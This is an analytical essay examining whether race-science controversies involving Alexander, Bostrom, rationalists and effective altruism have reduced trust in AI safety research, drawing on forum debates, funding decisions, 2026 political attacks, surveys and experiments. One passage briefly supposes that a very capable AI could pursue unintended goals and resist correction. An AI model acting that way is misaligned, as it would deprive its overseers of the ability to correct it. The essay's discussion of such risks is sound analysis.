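The most specific objections to Thorstad's *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)* are in the discussion under Evan Gaensbauer's (2024) EA Forum post sharing it. One reader compared Thorstad's quotations with the originals. In one passage, Alexander imagines journalists writing about other people the way they write about EA, including a mock complaint that Mark Zuckerberg is a good father only to whitewash his reputation. The next sentence makes the satire obvious by proposing that it should be harder for people to be nice to their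 children, but Thorstad left it out.

Thorstad also reported that Alexander would make Charles Murray "welfare czar". Alexander wrote this in answer to a question about what he would do if he woke up as Donald Trump. In the same answer, he put Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, in charge of the Treasury and made Bernie Sanders vice president so that Republicans wouldn't dare impeach Trump. David Mathers, a forum user who mostly agrees with Thorstad about Alexander, at first saw no significant difference between Thorstad's report and Alexander's answer. After reading the whole list, he called it a comic exaggeration of Alexander's real leanings and said Thorstad could have flagged that.

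These faults make Alexander look worse than the originals do. But they are side issues, because the 2014 email and the review of Hanania's book, neither of which depends on a joke, are better evidence of his views on race.

Another reader complained that Thorstad lists statements outside the range of acceptable opinion without showing that any of them is false. Thorstad can establish what Alexander believes without rebutting it, but he needs a rebuttal to show that the belief reflects badly on Alexander's judgment, and for that he relies on work geneticists have done elsewhere. His reluctance to argue the point makes sense in a series that treats debating race science as harmful, but it won't persuade undecided readers.

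In December 2024 a different critic called the post unfair and unethical, mainly because it opens with an unconfirmed private email. Thorstad replied that the email was one source among several, that he had labelled it "alleged", and that he had left out other documents he could not authenticate. He also pointed out that the post credits Alexander with one of the best-known criticisms of neoreaction. His reply answers the objection to the email well, but it doesn't address the shortened quotations.

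The same critic told Thorstad that the post "undermines your credibility elsewhere". Mathers objected that anyone can check Thorstad's philosophical arguments for themselves. He treated Alexander the same way, distrusting his political judgment but still thinking well of his writing on antidepressants and the replication crisis in science.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres is a former longtermist. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements whose followers look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and the settlement of space. Gebru and Torres use the bundle to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general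 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

The critics begin with intellectual ancestry. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarized on DAIR's site, traces the values behind much of the drive for AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The clearest link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. But Huxley had also co-written *We Europeans*, a 1935 book attacking Nazi race theory, so a movement with roots in eugenics doesn't necessarily inherit its racism.

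The seven also share people and institutions. This overlap is well documented and is the strongest part of the case for treating them as a family. Bostrom posted to the Extropians list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, ran the Future of Humanity Institute and did much to shape longtermism. Yudkowsky was on the same list before he started LessWrong.

Gebru and Torres argue that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Torres had already opened a series in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* with Bostrom's 1996 email (Torres, 2023). The first instalment describes longtermism as partly fuelled by scientific racism. The email shows what one founder wrote as a student. Showing that such attitudes are widespread among people building AGI would require a survey of them, or at least a comparison with similar people in other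 industries.

In the last step of their argument, Gebru and Torres say these attitudes lead to systems that hurt marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. AI systems can treat groups unequally, but biased training data and commercial haste explain much of that without any influence from eugenics. The complaint about accountability is stronger, since a company can advertise its concern for humanity while it races its competitors, whatever its founders believe.

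### Replies to Gebru and Torres

The fullest reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to both communities. Brennan grants that the TESCREAL concept is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely decide the future and that human minds are not unique. A medieval peasant, Brennan writes, would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

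But Brennan says Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also finds little evidence that people act on the alarming thought experiments Torres quotes. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether someone gives AI priority over climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years.

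Brennan spends much of the rest on Torres's own calls to slow or stop technological innovation, which have no bearing on whether Torres is right about longtermism, and never takes up the claim about eugenics. The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had come closer in a 2023 essay, where they objected that the acronym lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets.

Torres has since shifted emphasis towards money and conduct. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls EA "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization", and warns that the company's expected stock market listing will bring EA billions of dollars. The article opens with Bankman-Fried's fraud and the movement's spending on a mansion near Oxford, not with race.

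### Are the claims about AI risk false?

Even if Bostrom and Alexander were wrong or repugnant about race, it does not follow that AI is not dangerous. Whether a very capable AI would pursue goals its designers never intended, and resist correction, depends on how such systems work, not on what anyone wrote in an email. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all committed eugenicists, but they built much of modern statistics, and tools such as the correlation coefficient are still valid.

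Thorstad doesn't make this inference. Gebru and Torres come closer to it, because it is easy to mistake an explanation of why people talk about extinction for an answer to what they say. Even a correct account of their motives wouldn't show whether the danger is real.

### Is the community's judgment less reliable?

Most people can't check the arguments about AI themselves and have to rely partly on someone's word. For them, that person's bad error in another field is relevant evidence. How much it should count depends on how well errors in that field predict errors about AI.

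Suppose 100 writers each answer one yes-or-no question about AI and one about the genetics of race, and 20 get each question wrong. A reader who knows nothing else should give each writer an 80 percent chance of being right about AI. The reader then learns that one writer got the genetics question wrong. If the errors are unrelated, 4 of the 20 writers who got it wrong will also be wrong about AI, so the chance stays at 80 percent. If writers who get one question wrong are more likely to get the other wrong, more than 4 will be wrong on both, and the chance falls. The last column of the table shows the probability the reader should give an alarming claim about AI after this writer asserts it, if the reader gave it 10 percent beforehand.

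| Correlation between the errors | Wrong on AI, out of the 20 wrong on genetics | Trust in the writer on AI | Reader's probability for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Weak (about 0.13) | 6 | 70% | 21% |
| Strong (about 0.38) | 10 | 50% | 10% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The last column assumes that the writer errs equally often in both directions. A weak correlation somewhat reduces the writer's influence. A strong one makes the writer's word no more informative than a coin toss, so the reader's probability returns to 10 percent. It doesn't fall below that, because losing the writer's testimony is not evidence against the claim.

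The argument for the strong-correlation row is that one habit could produce both kinds of error. Rationalists pride themselves on following arguments to conclusions that respectable people avoid, and on race some of them preferred bloggers to geneticists. They also took AI risk seriously when most AI researchers did not. If they did so out of a taste for forbidden conclusions, their early confidence about AI deserves less weight. Mathers adds that many rationalists dismissed the *New York Times* article on Alexander as a smear before checking it, which he calls a failure of the community's reasoning. People who defend a friend this way might also dismiss criticism of a favourite theory without checking it.

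However, the two fields rely on different kinds of evidence. Much of AI safety now consists of experiments on models, which other laboratories can repeat, and most of the people who run them did not take part in the arguments about IQ. The community has also sometimes funded criticism of itself. The Global Priorities Institute employed Thorstad while he attacked longtermism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety, funded his paper against some well-known arguments that AI will seek power. But one admiring reader complained that EA organizations had briefly acknowledged his work and then ignored it.

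Researchers could get better evidence from the public, scored forecasts that many people in these circles make. They could test whether those who accept HBD do worse on questions about AI that have since been settled. They could also measure how common the belief is, which posts about prominent people cannot show. Nobody appears to have done either. Without such data my guess is no better than anyone's, but accepting HBD seems more likely to correlate weakly with poor judgment in technical research, and more strongly with poor judgment in broad predictions about society, where the same people rely more on intuition.

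In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that some defenders of the singularity hypothesis had retreated to a "weak" version while denying that they had ever claimed more. If he is right, this is better evidence of how reliable they are on AI than anything they have written about race.

### Should the community have power over whom AI serves?

Here the question is whether to trust people with power. Someone may be right that AI is dangerous and still be a poor choice to decide whose interests it should serve. If a person doubts that Black people are as intelligent as white people, or doesn't mind when colleagues do, Black people have a reason to object to that person deciding on their behalf. They don't have to show that the person has already harmed them, because the burden of proof is on whoever wants the power.

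To apply this to AI safety, critics would still need to show that people who hold such views, or tolerate them, influence AI companies or policy. They would also need to show that the views could plausibly affect decisions, such as which harms get research money, whom a company hires, or whose complaints it takes seriously. It also matters who would gain influence if safety researchers lost it, since it may go to executives who are no more accountable.

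The evidence on influence is mixed. Alexander has readers but no authority over any AI company, and Bostrom's institute has closed. But if Torres is right about Anthropic's ties to EA, the movement's attitudes matter more than they did when it mostly produced blog posts and charitable donations. Thorstad complained on Into AI Safety that the term "AI safety" has come to mean existential risk, making it harder to get money and attention for dangers such as military AI. However, the podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA, gave just over twice as much to global health and related work as to AI safety in 2024. Much of EA's health giving goes to poor countries in Africa, which would be hard to explain if contempt for Africans drove the movement.

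This inference requires the critics to prove the least of the three. It supports outside oversight better than it supports excluding anyone, because oversight would protect people against a biased company whether or not its founders had any connection to LessWrong.

### How much of AI safety comes from outside these circles?

The idea of dangerous AI is older than either community. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would be beneficial only if the machine were docile enough to stay under control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and neither came to the field through LessWrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, thinks such fears are badly overblown. Their disagreement is technical, and a reader can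 follow it without knowing anything about Manifest.

Funding is more concentrated. Haimes estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about $136 million of the roughly $180 million that went to AI safety in 2024, or about three-quarters. The estimate is rough because he included grants that Open Philanthropy had filed under another heading, and it probably leaves out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Accepting a grant also doesn't make someone an effective altruist. Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley has taken Open Philanthropy's money, was a leading AI researcher long before EA existed.

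There is no good count of how many AI safety researchers belong to these communities. People outside them also support the case for AI risk, so it does not depend on Bostrom or Alexander. But one funder provides so much of the money that EA has a large influence on which research happens, including research by people who have never been involved in the movement.

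## Has AI safety lost trust because of these episodes?

Good evidence of lost trust would be members of the public, funders or officials saying they trust AI safety researchers less partly because of the race controversies. Many people now say they distrust the field, especially since September 2026, when its warnings became national news in the United States, but most give other reasons. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the controversies overlapped with a large fraud and later with a partisan fight over regulation.

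The clearest cases of people being put off are the three who avoided Manifest or hesitated to go, and even they objected to the speakers, not to AI safety. To have a wider effect, the controversies would have to influence institutions with money or authority. The two most likely examples are Oxford University and the foundation Good Ventures.

### Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after he published his 1996 email. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The statement does not mention the email. Oxford said only that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had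 decided to close the institute after doing so.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes years of friction between the institute and the university. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with companies and charities without going through the university's procedures. The faculty thought the institute ignored its rules. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant paid into their account. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned. He told Bostrom in a letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it.

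The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email cannot have caused it. But the email may have made it harder to rescue the institute. Ough reports that after Torres found the email, Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. The university refused to discuss the institute's future with staff because that was a matter for Bostrom as director. During these years senior staff were looking for a way out, including a move to the Faculty of Physics. One former member told Ough that the controversy had further damaged FHI's reputation.

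Bostrom says that when he asked, Oxford told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. The university has not contradicted him. Someone it had consulted about FHI before the email came out later wrote on the EA Forum that the email can't have helped win allies, but that relations were already "highly dysfunctional".

The email probably weakened an institute that was already failing, and the closure is poor evidence that Oxford had lost trust in research on AI risk. The same faculty continued to house the Global Priorities Institute, which was also close to EA but published more conventional philosophy.

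### Good Ventures

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) grants. In June 2024, the month of the second Manifest, Good Ventures announced on the EA Forum, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants. It also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term, but it expected to keep increasing its grants in most of its existing areas.

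Some of the money had gone to rationalist projects. Answering questions about the decision in the forum's comments, Moskovitz wrote that rationalists were the force that "actively makes room for it (via decoupling norms)", even in spaces where they were guests. He called another forum post from the previous week a stark example. He added that he could not control the norms the EA community chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

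He did not specify in the comment what "it" was. Some forum users plausibly inferred that he meant racism, because the announcement came so soon after Manifest and decoupling is the usual defence of discussing race and IQ.

Moskovitz also disputed the popular summary that he was protecting his image. He had agreed with someone's guess that he and Tuna had strong opinions about things that might hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that could burden them further. People then began describing his reason as fear of bad publicity. He replied that he had taken the second half of the guess to go beyond reputation, that his own example was not about reputation at all, and that people were ignoring the other issues he had raised.

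One of those was limited capacity. He wrote that the foundation had treated its money as practically infinite and assumed that everything else it needed was infinite too. He now thought AI safety deserved more of those other resources, even as he pulled back from parts of the rationalist community.

Habryka, whose nonprofit has a stake in the matter, puts more weight on image. In a podcast interview, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he says Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, a project then had to be *obviously* low-risk to get money, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts call the episode "pretty one sided". If his dates are right, the change began after the FTX collapse and Bostrom's apology, but before the 2024 Manifest and the *Guardian*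 article.

This is the best example of a major funder acting on a dislike of rationalist norms, and the race controversies may well have contributed. It cost some rationalists money. But it doesn't show that a funder lost trust in AI safety, and Moskovitz's comments suggest he didn't.

### The Trump administration's attacks in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a public post warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the post within a day. Several heads of AI companies then called for slower development, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. In mid-September the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

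The officials mainly accused EA of spreading unfounded fear. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, as saying that the push for AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump's adviser David Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organizations whose regulations could make the United States less competitive.

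Sacks also called the aim "Global AI Governance" and a power grab by "globalist institutions", as quoted in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, an article in *The Nation* (Futrelle, 2026). Breitbart had been publishing much the same theory for months.

The third charge concerned Anthropic, which earlier in the year had refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract with no restrictions on the use of its AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked the company's "defective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes Hegseth accusing the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military.

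A memo by a political adviser to Trump who was not on the White House staff then began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and describe it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The memo says that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, among the people who built the network. Both deny being effective altruists. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism, legal protections for "digital minds" and Sam Bankman-Fried.

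Race science is not among the charges in any of this reporting. The memo's complaint is closer to the opposite, that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". Accusing effective altruists of looking down on Africans would do little to help someone make that case to Trump.

Writers outside the government also alleged secret organizing. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation in the conservative *Stanford Review*, alleges that political committees, charities and research groups ran a premeditated campaign to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first believed Coxon's story, but in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) he concluded that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the industry and that an EA network had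 helped him time his exit for publicity.

These officials and writers distrust AI safety, some of them intensely. But the administration already opposed regulating AI, so it had a motive to attack people who wanted regulation, regardless of what Alexander or Bostrom had written.

### Critics on the left and in the press

If race science is hurting the field's reputation anywhere, it is most likely doing so on the left, where people care most about racism. The socialist magazine Jacobin did raise the issue early on. *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023) opens with Bostrom's email and presents it as surprising from an institute with such a universal name. By late 2026 the magazine had a different complaint. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) says the movement increasingly cares only about other effective altruists.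 One of its examples is Chen's grant programme, Manifund, which had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted for her part in the FTX fraud.

The two big left-wing magazine articles of that autumn also open with other subjects. Futrelle begins with Trump's fears for the stock market. He ridicules the administration's conspiracy theories but says EA's excesses are "far worse" than doom-mongering. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in *The New Republic*, begins with the collapse of FTX and argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

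In the subtitle of his long essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan writes that the rationalist community incubated "salvation stories, abusive experiments, race science, and an affection for autocracy", and that this matters because its alumni now want the public to trust them on AI. He thinks people can't weigh Coxon's warning properly without knowing the community behind it. His introduction describes a ceremony in Berkeley about the possible end of humanity, workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter group whose members have been linked to six deaths. Race science is one of several charges in the essay, and any of them could have swayed readers who finish it less trusting.

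*We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published by the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, is closer to a direct report of lost trust. The writer says it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI belong to these communities. His stated reason, which has nothing to do with race, is that he finds their ideas absurd, particularly their preoccupation with extinction in the very distant future. He also warns readers not to conclude from this that AI is fine.

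The blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, argues in *EA Safety* (2026) that they are good at quantifying uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. In his view, they will lower their confidence from 80 to 60 percent more readily than they will admit that another discipline or moral tradition captures something their framework can't represent. He used to think this was harmless, but now considers the rationalists too powerful to ignore.

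Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, writes as someone who wants AI safety to succeed. He objects to EA's closeness to AI companies and its willingness to let machines inherit the future, and would rather have humanists in charge. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which takes extreme risks from AI seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the same publication that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines. Both men think EA influence makes AI more dangerous. Their essays could lead a reader to distrust effective altruists and also worry more about AI.

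### What surveys show

A leaked email or a conference in Berkeley cannot have reduced most people's trust in AI safety, because most people have not heard of those involved. In early 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 American adults and estimated that roughly 3 to 7 percent knew of effective altruism, depending on how strictly it tested their answers. The FTX scandal and the attacks of 2026 have surely raised that figure, but Futrelle still wrote in September 2026 that the vast majority of Americans had never heard of effective altruism.

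Concern about AI is much more widespread. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll from around September 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She observes that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign against EA. The poll didn't ask about the people who warn of AI, so respondents could fear AI and still distrust AI safety researchers. Even so, the field's most alarming claim had wide public support after years of bad publicity for the communities that first promoted it. Coxon had spent formative years among London rationalists.

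Surveys of effective altruists are more informative because effective altruists know about the controversies. When Rethink Priorities asked them about FTX soon after its collapse, nearly a third said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Around the end of 2023, it asked what made people dissatisfied with EA. Among those who gave a main reason, about a fifth named how the movement ranks causes, and similar shares named its leadership, its record on diversity and inclusion, and scandals.

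People who gave either of the last two answers may have had Bostrom's email in mind. But "scandals" also covers FTX and complaints of sexual misconduct, and someone may care about diversity without having heard of HBD. The race-science controversies may have affected insiders' views, but the survey didn't measure that effect. It also asked about satisfaction with EA, and someone can be dissatisfied with the movement and still trust its research on AI.

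The movement's demographics are also ambiguous evidence of lost trust. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists that Forlini cites, 75 percent were white, 68.8 percent were men, and the average age was 32.4. Talk of race and IQ may put off people of colour who would otherwise join. But recruiting from elite universities and the technology industry would also produce similar demographics, and nobody surveyed the people who stayed away.

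### Experiments on attacking a scientist

Experiments can test whether attacks on a person change what others believe about that person's claims. The best-known study is *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, which Barnes and colleagues published in PLoS ONE in 2018. They ran one experiment with 439 college students and another with 199 adults. Participants read a series of scientific claims and rated their attitude to each. Some claims came with a criticism of the evidence, an attack on the scientist who made the claim, or both.

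Attacking the scientist could lower belief in a scientist's claims about as much as criticizing the evidence did. Alleging a conflict of interest could do as much damage as alleging fraud, although a conflict of interest only gives someone a motive to mislead.

A person who learns about Alexander's email just before reading his case for AI risk will therefore plausibly find the case less convincing. But the experiments concerned fraud and conflicts of interest, which bear on whether a scientist's results are honest. Holding an offensive or mistaken belief about race is a different kind of fault, and its effect might be smaller, or larger if readers feel disgust and want nothing to do with the author. The experiments apply more directly to the complaint about industry ties, which alleges a conflict of interest.

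The study was also simpler than real life, since participants saw each claim from only one scientist and rated it immediately. People hear about AI risk from many sources, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies, and discrediting one source matters less when others make the same claim. The effect should be strongest for someone who gets nearly all their information about AI from one rationalist writer.

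### Separating race from the other causes

FTX is the cause of lost trust with the strongest evidence. Effective altruists told surveyors that their leaders lost trust because of it, and journalists and left-wing critics still bring up Bankman-Fried four years later, as does the White House memo. Williams complains mainly about industry ties, which Torres has also criticized recently. Partisan politics explains the administration's attacks better than anything Bostrom wrote, given what the officials said and when.

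Fewer people cite race as a reason for their distrust. They are Duncan, the 2023 Jacobin writer, Gebru and Torres in their TESCREAL argument, and the people who avoided Manifest. Most of them object to EA or to rationalists, and they usually have other objections too. Moskovitz may also belong on this list, depending on what he meant by "it".

The available data can't separate the damage done by the race-science controversies from the damage done by FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Bostrom published his email in January 2023, so any fall in trust measured that spring could come from either. The *Guardian* article about Lighthaven combined the two subjects. People who already dislike a movement also tend to collect reasons for disliking it, so the reasons they list may not be the ones that changed their minds.

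Researchers could run an experiment to separate the effects of the FTX fraud, the race controversies and the industry ties. They could randomly assign readers to see a short account of one of the three, or no account, and then ask everyone how much they trust a warning from an AI safety researcher. This would measure how much each account changes readers' trust. Estimating the damage so far would also require knowing how many people have heard about each one, and FTX was by far the biggest news.
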